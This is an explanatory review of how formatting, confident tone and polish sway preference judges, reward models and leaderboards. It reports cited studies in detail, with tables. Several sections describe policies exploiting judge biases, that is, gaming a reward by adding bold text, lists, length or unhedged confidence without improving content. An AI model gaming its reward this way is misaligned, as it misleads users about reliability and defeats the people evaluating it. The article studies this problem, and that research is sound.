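# How Style and Formatting Win Over Preference Judges: Lists, Bold Text, Confident Tone and Polish in Reward Models and Leaderboards

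## How answers are judged, and what counts as style

Style bias in preference judging is the tendency to favour an answer for how it looks or sounds when its content is no better than the alternative's. In preference judging, a person or program reads two answers to the same question and picks one. These choices play a large part in training language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and in ranking them on leaderboards.

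A preference judge picks which answer is better. It may be a person, a reward model (a model trained on past picks to give an answer a numerical score) or an LLM judge (a general-purpose language model prompted to compare or grade answers). *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reported strong biases toward particular formats in all three. Some tasks don't need a judge, since a program can check a sum or run code against tests. Advice, explanation and most other writing can't be checked this way, so the judge's taste matters a great deal.

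### From a vote to a score

Suppose a user asks why a loaf of bread came out dense. A language model drafts two answers, and a person marks one as better. The prompt, the two answers and the person's choice make up a preference pair. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard recipe for using such pairs. It describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank outputs, and drew the comparisons from about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, so one prompt can supply several comparisons.

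A vote records which answer a person preferred, but not why. A contractor who chose an answer because its diagnosis was right produces the same data as one who chose it because it was easy to skim. Some labelling interfaces also ask how strongly the person prefers an answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce the reply to a win or loss before training (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

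The reward model has to recover a score from many such records. Developers usually start from an existing language model and add a small final layer that outputs a single number. To connect the numbers with the votes they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. If A scores 1 point higher than B, e^−1 is about 0.37, so A's chance is 1/1.37, or 73%. A 2-point lead gives A an 88% chance. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these chances, because they depend only on the difference between scores.

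Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Each pair contributes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual winner. If the model scored the winner 1 point higher, the penalty is 0.31; if the person had voted the other way, it would be 1.31. Training therefore raises the score for features that winning answers share. If bulleted answers win more often than others, scoring bullets higher reduces the penalty even if the bullets weren't the reason they won, unless the model can already predict those wins from the content.

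An LLM judge needs no fitting of this kind. Lambert reprints a widely known prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which asks a model to compare two answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and then name a winner or a tie. The prompt includes instructions to disregard the answers' order and length and the assistants' names, but none about formatting or tone. Developers also use LLM judges instead of people to label preference pairs, so a reward model can learn another model's preferences, though Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

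Public rankings use the same kind of vote. Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, shows users two anonymous answers side by side and ranks models by the users' votes. In 2024 its operators began to adjust the ranking for style.

### From a score to a trained model

The language model being trained is called the policy. The score it is trained to raise is called a proxy because it stands in for a quality that nobody can measure directly.

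Best-of-n sampling uses the score without training the policy. The policy drafts n answers, and the developer keeps the one the judge scores highest. PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optization) train the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. PPO compares each score with the prediction of a second learned model and limits the size of each update. GRPO drops the second model and compares each answer's score with the average score for a group of answers to the same prompt. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one.

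Unrestrained, a policy can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes the usual restraint, a penalty on distance from the starting model. The distance is the KL divergence: for answers that the policy itself produces, take the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for the answer and the starting model's, and average. Training then maximizes

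average score − β × KL divergence

where a larger β holds the policy closer to where it began. DPO has the same trade-off built into its loss.

Lambert derives an exact solution to this objective. The ideal policy gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A mild preference in the judge can therefore become an overwhelming one in the policy. If two answers have the same content but one is bulleted and scores 1 point higher, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 73% chance that the judge prefers the bulleted one, or odds of 2.7 to 1. If the starting model wrote the two versions equally often, the ideal policy at β = 1 writes the bulleted one at those same odds. At β = 0.1, the setting Zhang and colleagues chose for their DPO runs, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. Training moves the policy toward this optimum, but in practice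 it usually stops well short.

### What counts as a style feature

A style feature is a property of presentation that can change while the content stays the same. Zhang and colleagues give an unusually clean case. Two models sorted the same headline into the same news category, Arts & Culture; one set the words in bold, and GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred that answer. Most cases are less tidy. Here is a reply to the question about dense bread in plain prose:

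> The dough probably did not rise for long enough. Let it double in size before you bake it, keep it somewhere warm while it rises, and check that the yeast has not expired.

And here it is again with bold text, bullets and a confident opening:

> There is one reason your bread is dense: **the dough did not rise for long enough.** Here is the fix:
>
> - **Let it double in size** before you bake it.
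> - **Keep it somewhere warm** while it rises.
> - **Check the yeast** has not expired.

Both versions give the same advice. Removing the bold and bullets from the second version loses no facts, so by the test above they are style. But the second version also drops "probably" from its opening, which changes the meaning. If the baker's dough rose well and the flour was the problem, the opening is now a false statement instead of a reasonable guess. Because a hedge indicates how far to trust a claim, confident wording counts as pure style only when both versions convey the same degree of certainty.

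Even bullets can affect what a reader gets from an answer. Someone following a recipe while cooking can find the next step faster in a list than in a paragraph. Lambert objects to dismissing preference training as "just style" on roughly these grounds, arguing that the way an answer presents information affects how well a person takes it in. A judge who rewards a list of steps because it is easier to follow is not making a mistake, but rewarding a list that breaks a connected argument into fragments would be one. Whether a feature helps depends on the question and the reader, so no catalogue of good and bad formatting can settle what counts as bias.

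Researchers handle the problem with counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single style feature. Zhang and colleagues collected answers that contained a given pattern and removed only that pattern, which gave them 200 pairs for each pattern. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to add the feature. Rewriting can also smooth the grammar or change the word choice, so they had the model rewrite the result again without the feature and compared the two rewrites, which should share similar side effects.

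The two groups also differ over what an unbiased judge would do. For Zhang and colleagues, it would choose the formatted version about half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature and used the rate of human preference as the standard. Under the 50% standard, any preference for lists counts as bias, even if readers have good reason for it. Comparing the model with people misses any weakness they share, and people who judge quickly may well favour an answer because it looks organized. Neither standard measures quality itself, and a result measured against one does not carry over to the other.

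Some features studied in this literature are not style under this definition. Bharadwaj and colleagues include vagueness among their five biases, but in their example the vague and specific answers make different claims. The specific one explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague one lists general benefits. A judge who prefers the vague answer is weighing content badly.

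### Length as the comparison case

Answer length was the first bias of this kind that researchers studied widely, notably in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026), that work found that answers grew longer over successive rounds of training, through repetition and empty phrases, and that the added length accounted for a large part of the apparent improvement. In response, benchmarks such as AlpacaEval began correcting their scores for length.

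Features other than length need their own study because a policy can add bold text or a confident opening with hardly any extra words, which a length correction would miss. These features are also harder to correct for than length because many answers contain no bold text or emojis, leaving little data for a statistical adjustment.

Lambert put the same question to two Tülu 3 models, one from before and one from after preference training with a length-controlled form of DPO. The earlier model wrote four paragraphs of prose. The later one gave similar information in five numbered points with bold headings, followed by a list of applications and a list of challenges. Its answer was also longer, despite the length control. A single pair of answers proves little about training in general, but it does show more formatting after training in a model whose developers had tried to control length.

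### A judge's bias and a policy's exploitation of it

Bias in a judge and exploitation by a policy are easily confused, but the evidence for each is different. A bias is a property of the judge alone. Researchers can measure it on counterfactual pairs without training anything, and it exists even if no model ever exploits it. Exploitation is a change in the policy during training, in which its answers come to contain more of the feature the judge favors and their scores rise faster than their quality.

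A policy trained against a biased judge does not always learn to exploit the bias. If the policy never writes emojis, training cannot reward it for them, and a strong KL penalty can keep it close to its original behavior. Heavy formatting does not prove exploitation either, since a model can learn to use bullets by imitating demonstrations before any judge scores its answers. Showing exploitation requires comparing the policy before and after training, preferably alongside a second run with a less biased judge.

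Zhang and colleagues give a good reason to expect that a judge's preference for formatting will often lead a policy to overuse it. A policy can change an answer's format much more easily than it can make the answer more accurate or useful, and methods that score its new answers throughout training give it repeated opportunities to gain reward this way. In their view, the danger remains even if people do want some formatting, because the policy can keep adding more long after it stops helping readers.

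How serious this is depends on why the judge picks the bulleted answer. It may be judging quality imperfectly, making a few errors in favor of the styled answer and a few against it. Or it may be responding to the bullets themselves, in which case a model trained on its preferences will learn to add bullets whether or not its answers improve.

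## Preference for lists, bold text, headings and emojis

Researchers measure a judge's preference for formatting in two ways. One is to take answers the judge has already compared and count how often the preferred and rejected ones contain a feature such as a list. This method uses real answers and can cover hundreds of thousands of choices, but winning answers may contain more lists only because better writers use them. The other is to make counterfactual pairs by removing the list formatting from an answer, then have the judge compare the two versions. This method keeps the content nearly fixed, so it comes much closer to showing that the list caused the choice, but one of the two answers is artificial.

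Zhang and colleagues used both methods in 2024. The judges they tested are now old, but no later study compares as many features and kinds of judge.

### Counting features in real comparisons

The study counted seven features: length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure". It used four collections of preference judgments. One contains about 50,000 pairs judged by users of Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 judged two others, comparing answers from 258 models with reference answers on the AlpacaEval benchmark and grading each answer in the UltraFeedback dataset on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The fourth, RLHFlow, pools 700,000 pairs from many open datasets with different judges.

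Each cell gives the percentage of preferred answers that contain the feature, then the percentage of rejected ones.

| Feature | People, Chatbot Arena | GPT-4, AlpacaEval | GPT-4, UltraFeedback | Mixed judges, RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.61 / 4.54 | 42.76 / 16.78 | 3.15 / 2.62 | 2.40 / 1.74 |
| Lists | 38.84 / 31.67 | 61.73 / 49.96 | 34.52 / 27.88 | 14.99 / 10.77 |
| Emojis | 0.73 / 0.62 | 1.99 / 1.40 | 1.08 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.61 |
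| Exclamation marks | 18.52 / 15.77 | 23.34 / 21.84 | 22.50 / 23.96 | 15.41 / 15.93 |
| Links | 1.20 / 1.08 | 1.58 / 1.32 | 3.17 / 2.32 | 2.15 / 1.89 |
| Affirmative opening | 7.30 / 6.45 | 10.08 / 9.11 | 10.94 / 11.73 | 5.58 / 5.19 |
| Mean length in words | 192 / 160 | 325 / 239 | 198 / 175 | 167 / 140 |

People and GPT-4 both favoured bold text and lists. Zhang and colleagues also concluded that GPT-4's preferences are typically stronger, and that it favours emojis and links while people do not. Their main evidence for stronger preferences is bold text, which was 2.5 times as common in the answers GPT-4 preferred on AlpacaEval as in those it rejected, compared with 1.7 times for people. For lists the ratio was about 1.2 for both judges, and for exclamation marks the difference between preferred and rejected answers was larger for people than for GPT-4.

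The contrast over emojis and links is also weaker than it sounds. People's preferred answers contained both slightly more often, but the differences are about 55 answers with emojis and 60 with links in nearly 50,000 pairs, which is close to what chance could produce. An earlier version of the paper gave the share of preferred answers with emojis as 0.073%, a tenth of the final figure. That would have meant that people strongly avoid emojis, and the paper's conclusion may be based on that earlier figure.

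GPT-4 and the Arena's users were also judging different answers. About 30% of the AlpacaEval answers contained bold text, against 6% of the Arena's. The AlpacaEval answers came from 258 models of very unequal ability, and the better models may have used more bold. On UltraFeedback, GPT-4 showed only a small gap for bold text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that grading specific qualities, instead of giving an overall verdict, made its judgments depend more on content. That may be right, but the UltraFeedback answers also came from different models. Lists were still about 1.2 times as common in the preferred answers, the same ratio as on AlpacaEval.

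Individual pairs show that a count may not closely match its label. To illustrate the preference for links, Zhang and colleagues use a prompt that asks for sentences from sources such as the Guardian or Forbes containing the phrase "There are great options". The preferred answer gives two sentences and names those publications as the sources, while the rejected one declines to quote copyrighted text. The preferred answer contains no web address, and GPT-4 had an obvious reason to choose it because the other answer refused the request.

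A regression can separate some of the effects of formatting features that appear together. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 comparisons among 116 models on Compar:IA, a French arena where people vote. It extended the Bradley-Terry model so that the odds of winning depended on which models wrote the answers and on how much formatting each answer used. When lists were the only formatting feature in the regression, an increase of one standard deviation in their use was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning. When the regression also included bold text, headings, emojis and code blocks, the figure for lists fell to 6.6%. The estimate for headings, which Zhang and colleagues did not count, also fell by about 60%, to roughly 10%. Much of the apparent effect of lists and headings in a simple count therefore comes from other formatting that appears alongside them.

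Bold text had the largest association with votes, at 19%, which would raise an even chance of winning to about 54%. Emojis had a small positive association of around 4%, and code blocks had no detectable association. Even this regression cannot rule out that a model's formatted answers were better than its other answers. To rule that out, researchers have to change the answer itself.

### Removing a feature from an answer

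For their counterfactual pairs, Zhang and colleagues collected answers to Chatbot Arena prompts from seven small open chat models. They tested six of the seven features, leaving out length, which is hard to cut without cutting content. Each win rate below is the percentage of a feature's 200 pairs in which a judge preferred the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win. A judge with no preference that never called a tie would score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time, so small departures from 50% are weak evidence of a preference.

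| Judge | How it judges | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Prompted language model | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| Skywork-Critic | Language model trained as a critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| Pairwise-model | Reads both answers together | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 |
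| ArmoRM | Reward model that scores several qualities | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| FsfairX | Bradley-Terry reward model | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | FsfairX after training against other biases | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |
| Zephyr | DPO-trained model used as a judge | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |

In every column, GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic preferred the version with the feature. Pairwise-model did too, except in the last column, where it was close to neutral. The other four judges showed no such general preference. ArmoRM chose the bold version 98% of the time, was neutral on lists at 50.5%, and usually chose the version without links. FsfairX chose the bold version almost as often but chose the version with emojis only 15% of the time. Zhang and colleagues credit ArmoRM's neutrality to its separate scores for different qualities. If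 so, it is odd that the same design did not also make it neutral on bold text.

FsfairX was trained on the RLHFlow collection, and its preferences lean the same way as that data for all six features. Emojis were only slightly rarer in the preferred answers, by about one answer in 800, but the model rejected emojis in 85% of pairs. Zephyr's preferences did not always match its training data, UltraFeedback. The preferred answers there contained more bold text and fewer exclamation marks, yet Zephyr usually rejected the bold version and preferred exclamation marks 72% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call Zephyr's preferences consistent with its data, but for exclamation marks they are the reverse. Counting features in a dataset therefore does not reliably predict what a model trained on it will favour.

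Training a reward model to remove some biases can also change its other biases. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove several known biases, none of them about formatting. After this training, the preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. With 200 pairs, a rise that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

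A win rate measures how consistently a judge leans one way, which is different from how strongly. Zhang and colleagues give the wins, ties and losses behind each figure. With bold text, GPT-4 Turbo chose the formatted version in 80% of pairs, called 19% ties and chose the plain version in 1%. With lists it called 53% of the pairs ties, but when it did choose, it nearly always chose the list. (That breakdown works out to a win rate of 71%, not the 75.75% in the main results. Zephyr's result for lists has a larger discrepancy: 50% in one place and 82% in the other.)

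Reward models almost never give two versions exactly the same score, and a win counts in full however small the margin. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give an example with FsfairX. One answer explains autumn leaves with an invented "autumn hormone" in long, partly bold paragraphs, while the other is short, plain and correct. FsfairX scored the false answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap gives the false answer only a 50.4% chance of winning, but a table of win rates would count it as a full win. ArmoRM's 98% win rate could likewise come from either a large or a tiny bonus for bold text.

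Formatting can outweigh a difference in content. Zhang and colleagues describe two questions on which GPT-4 preferred answer B to answer A, then preferred A once it had bold text or a list. On one of them, which asked for the length of a building's shadow, both answers were correct but B used more rigorous notation. Because the two examples were selected, they don't show how often such reversals happen.

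### What removal can disturb

Bold text is the cleanest feature to remove, because deleting the asterisks leaves every word in place. Removing a list's bullets and line breaks can leave a run of fragments, which a judge may reject as bad prose. Removing a link takes away something the reader could have followed, and removing an opener such as "Sure, here are five countries" deletes words. An emoji may even be part of doing the task well, as in one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a request for a Twitter bio in a casual tone. The high win rates for bold text are therefore better evidence of a preference for layout than the equally high rates for links.

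The test also covers only answers in which a model added the feature itself. A judge might favor bold text on the key terms of an explanation but penalize it when it is scattered through a condolence letter. The win rates do not show whether or where more bold text would start to make an answer less likely to win.

Later researchers have tried to make pairs of answers that differ only in formatting. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 500 answers with Markdown, the code that chatbots use for bold text, lists and headings. They then told the model to make a plain version of each answer by deleting the code without paraphrasing. A program checked for leftover markup, and a manual check of 50 random pairs found no lost information. This method keeps the wording the same, but a list can still read badly without its formatting.

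*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) works inside the reward model to deal with the side effects of freer rewriting. It compares the reward model's internal representations of answers before and after many kinds of rewrite, and sets aside one component for whatever the rewrites have in common. This catches general side effects of rewriting, but would miss one that occurs only when a rewrite adds formatting.

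### Reward models measured in 2025 and 2026

The 2026 studies cover only open reward models, most of them from 2024. Within that sample, a preference for bold text is still common in models that nobody has corrected for it.

Shinoda and colleagues had three reward models rank five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. The table shows the share of pairs in which the higher-scoring answer had more of each feature, excluding ties.

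| Reward model | Bold | Paragraphs | Exclamation marks | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 2 billion parameters | 65% | 56% | 68% | 55% |
| FsfairX | 67% | 57% | 52% | 63% |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters | 67% | 55% | 65% | 51% |

INF-ORM was almost neutral on length but favoured the answer with more bold text in two-thirds of pairs, so length does not explain its preference for bold. It had this preference despite its size and having the best accuracy of the three models on standard reward-model tests.

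FsfairX chose bold text 95.5% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' removal test, but in the count, only 67% of its top-ranked answers had more bold text than its bottom-ranked ones. The figures for exclamation marks were 28.5% and 52%. The count compares separately written answers, whose many other differences dilute or hide the effect of any one feature. The removal test is therefore a better guide to what the reward model responds to, while the count shows how often each feature is favored in the choices used to train a policy.

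Shinoda and colleagues also split a standard benchmark by whether the correct answer had more or less of a feature than the wrong one. FsfairX was right 91% of the time when the correct answer had more exclamation marks and 71% when it had fewer. The gap probably reflects other differences between the two groups of questions, such as difficulty or length, because removing exclamation marks raised FsfairX's scores in the removal test. The split is uninformative for bold text, because the accuracies on pairs where the correct answer had less of it are all exactly 66.67% or 100%, which suggests there were only a handful of such pairs.

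#### When style and correctness conflict

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether style can outweigh correctness. Each question has a right and a wrong answer, both detailed and formatted in Markdown. A language model rewrites each answer in two plainer styles, one detailed but unformatted and one short. The right answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, the wrong answer has it in hard pairs, and the styles match in normal pairs.

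The table gives the accuracy of seven uncorrected models. Shinoda and colleagues tested INF-ORM, and Sun and colleagues tested the rest.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 90.7% | 75.8% | 43.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% |
| QRM | 87.8% | 73.4% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 85.5% | 73.3% | 51.0% |
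| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters | 92.8% | 79.7% | 52.4% |
| URM | 83.9% | 73.7% | 53.7% |

All seven models usually prefer the correct answer when the styles match. A score near 50% on the hard pairs means that the more elaborate style affects the model's choice about as much as correctness does. For the Tülu 3 model, style had more effect than correctness. The two models with RB2 in their names are from 2025 and do no better than the older ones.

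Accuracy varies widely by subject. On the hard pairs, Liu and colleagues found that five other reward models averaged 26% for chat, 32% for code, 41% for mathematics and 85% for safety. The newest of the five, a small Skywork model built on Qwen3, had the highest overall accuracy at 60%, but only 32% on chat. Sun and colleagues suggest that accuracy stays high on safety pairs because their content differs so clearly.

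These gaps reflect length as well as layout, since the wrong answer is also longer in two of the three kinds of hard pair. When Shinoda and colleagues applied a length-only correction to FsfairX, its accuracy rose from 50% to 80% on hard pairs and fell from 88% to 60% on easy pairs. Length, or something that rises with it, seems to explain most of this model's difficulty with hard pairs.

A test that Liu and colleagues built from real Arena votes also mixes length with layout. They selected 1,000 pairs in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown, but the voter preferred the shorter one. Five uncorrected reward models agreed with the voter 33% of the time on average, ranging from 20% to 51%. The selection also favours unusual votes. If most people prefer the longer answer to a question, a reward model that had learned the majority's taste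 perfectly would be marked wrong whenever the one recorded voter disagreed.

#### Models that penalize formatting

*reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for examining reward models, suggests that one Skywork model penalizes formatting. It reports an effect of −0.95 standard deviations for formatting in that model and +0.91 in ArmoRM. The test used only two pairs of answers, so it is weak evidence even for the direction of either preference. ArmoRM's result is consistent with its 98% win rate for bold text in 2024. The Skywork result is harder to reconcile with the RM-Bench figures, where a Skywork model's accuracy fell by 28 points when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. Both results could hold if that model penalizes Markdown but rewards length, although *reward-lens* also found a penalty for length, on three pairs.

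## Preference for confident tone, jargon and polished prose

Changing an answer's tone, vocabulary or polish means changing its words, which may change its meaning in a way that removing bold text does not. To show that a judge is biased on these features, researchers therefore need a standard for which version the judge should prefer. The standard is clearest for confidence, because anyone who knows the right answer can say whether the confidence was justified.

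### Hedged and direct answers

A reply to a factual question can be correct or wrong, and it can state its answer outright or hedge it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, hold that a sound judge should score the four combinations in this order:

correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

A hedge improves a wrong answer by giving the reader some warning, but it makes a correct answer slightly worse because the reader now has to check it.

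The ordering also implies that a judge that does not know the answer should prefer the direct version only when the answer is likely enough to be correct. Suppose the four replies are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the judge assigns probability p to the answer being correct. The direct version is worth 3p on average and the hedged version 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so the direct version is worth more only if p is above one half.

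Fein and colleagues tested five reward models against this ordering. Three belong to the 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and one is the Allen Institute model listed in the RM-Bench table above as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The questions came from four sets: school mathematics, the MMLU exam questions, the mixed reasoning tasks of BigBench, and PlausibleQA, which pairs general-knowledge questions with believable wrong answers. The direct reply was "The answer is X", and the hedged reply was "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X".

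The percentages below are ranges over the four sets. A judge that followed the ordering would score close to 100% in both of those columns.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong answer | Average accuracy lost when the correct answer has the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.7–10.0% | 26.5–66.8% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 3.3–23.9% | 46.7–62.8% | 23.1 points |
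| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 1.8–10.3% | 24.4–31.7% | 30.6 points |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 5.6–62.6% | 35.1–77.7% | 22.6 points |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 26.7–38.9% | 32.0–46.0% | 9.4 points |

In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the reward model usually preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer with one. The exception was the Allen Institute model on PlausibleQA. When the correct answer carried the hedge, the five models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The Skywork Llama model leads RewardBench 2, a standard ranking of reward models, yet it scored a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one on nearly three-quarters of the mathematics questions. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, by 9.4 points, but it started at about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

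To see whether reward models prefer direct answers less when they have the answer wrong, Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether the model had ranked the correct answer first when neither answer was hedged. A model that had not ranked it first rated the correct answer as less likely, so it ought to prefer that answer hedged. On MMLU, the Skywork Llama model chose the direct version 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 98.6% of the time when it had not. On mathematics, both figures were 100%. The Allen Institute model's preference for the direct version fell from 84.6% to 23.5% on PlausibleQA, and DeBERTa's fell by about 15 points on every set. The Skywork models, however, applied a nearly fixed penalty for hedging on two of the four sets, whether or not they had ranked the correct answer first.

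Some of the same models did better in a second test with different wording. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and noted which label earned the highest score. They then correlated that label with whether the model had originally picked the correct answer. The correlation was 0.35 for the Skywork Llama model, 0.27 for the Allen Institute model, 0.18 and 0.07 for the larger and smaller Skywork Qwen models, and zero for DeBERTa. The Skywork Llama model, which had one of the harshest penalties for hedging, was therefore also the best at matching a confidence label to its own accuracy. It has some information about when confidence is justified, but makes little use of it when scoring answers that say "I'm not entirely sure".

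The size of the penalty may be specific to this set-up, because the hedge was a single stock phrase and the answers were so short that it made up much of the text. A "probably" halfway through a long explanation might bring a much smaller penalty.

### How people respond to confidence

People also have trouble judging confident answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions about tone. One instruction was to sound cautious and uncertain, as if the model did not know the topic, and another was to sound authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers then marked factual errors, after being told to look things up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in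 which each group found a factual error.

| Tone requested | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone grew more assertive, the crowd workers reported fewer errors and the researchers found more. The workers reported errors at over half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at only about a tenth of it in assertive ones. The rise in the researchers' rate is less certain than the fall in the workers' rate. The researchers' 300 answers covered five instructions, so each rate is based on 60 answers or fewer, and the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% amounts to about eight errors. Hosking and colleagues also note that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. But even if the true error rate were the same for every tone, the workers would still have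 missed more errors in the assertive answers.

Other crowd workers rated each answer's quality and assertiveness, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. The correlation alone does not establish a bias, since a good answer may seem assertive because it is good. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and a refusal is a poor answer to a reasonable question in any tone. The missed errors are more worrying for anyone who trains a model on such votes, because they mean that asking people directly about accuracy does not remove the effect of tone.

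*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) concluded that annotators are biased against uncertainty but have no bias toward added certainty. The researchers searched the preference data behind the same DeBERTa reward model for phrases such as "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure". Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%. When the researchers compared answers pair by pair, plain statements beat both kinds of expression.

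The differences are small, and annotators may have rejected some hedged answers because they were wrong. In another part of the study, nine language models answered MMLU questions under prompts that mostly asked them to express their confidence or explain their reasoning. Answers that expressed doubt were correct 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers that expressed certainty and 25% for guessing. The hedged answers in the preference data may also have been wrong more often.

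Readers treat plain statements much like explicitly confident ones. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening of a reply to a hard trivia question and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on openings that expressed certainty nearly 90% of the time, and on plain ones such as "The answer is" about as often. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. Preferring plain statements to hedged ones therefore means preferring text that people take as certain, even if adding "I'm 100% certain" doesn't make it more appealing.

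The DeBERTa model trained on this data had the same order of preference. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, with only openings such as "I think it's" as the replies. Plain openings averaged 4.03, certain ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of nearly six points between plain and hedged openings makes the plain one almost certain to win. Fein and colleagues tested the same model with complete answers and found a much milder preference. On questions it had ranked correctly, it chose the direct version of a correct answer between 64% and 79% of the time. The use of sentence fragments probably exaggerated the effect in the capital-city test.

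Accurate hedges help readers decide when to trust an answer, so a judge that penalizes every hedge discourages something useful. In a 50-round trivia game, Zhou and colleagues had players decide whether to trust an assistant that was always right when it opened confidently and always wrong when it hedged. Players made the right decision 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They scored 76% in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, although the openings were reliable again by then.

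### Jargon, vagueness and structure against human votes

There is no correct answer to whether technical or plain wording should win, so the standard here is the human votes that Bharadwaj and colleagues collected. They studied five features: structure, jargon, vagueness, length, and flattery and agreement with the user, which is a separate bias.

To test jargon, the researchers had GPT-4o produce two rewrites for the judges to compare, one in specialist vocabulary and the other in everyday language. In the paper's example, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" becomes a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The researchers used 100 single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena to test structure, jargon and length. For vagueness, they used 100 questions about language processing research, reasoning that a vague reply to a scientific question is clearly worse.

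Two measures summarize the results. Let Δs be the judge's score for the version with the feature minus its score for the version without it. Over N pairs,

skew = (1/N) × Σ 1[Δs > 0]

miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ | 1[Δs > 0] − 1[most people prefer the version with the feature] |

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Skew is how often the judge picks the version with the feature, and miscalibration is how often the judge and the human majority disagree. The two can come apart. Suppose that out of four pairs a judge picks the jargon version in the first two, while people pick it in the second and third. Both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on half the pairs.

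All four reward models were open and trained on the Skywork preference collection. They picked the structured version 89.5% of the time and disagreed with people on about 15% of those pairs (12.6% in the paper's later fine-tuning experiment). On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people more than half the time. Reward models seem to have learned human preferences about structure, but not about jargon or vagueness.

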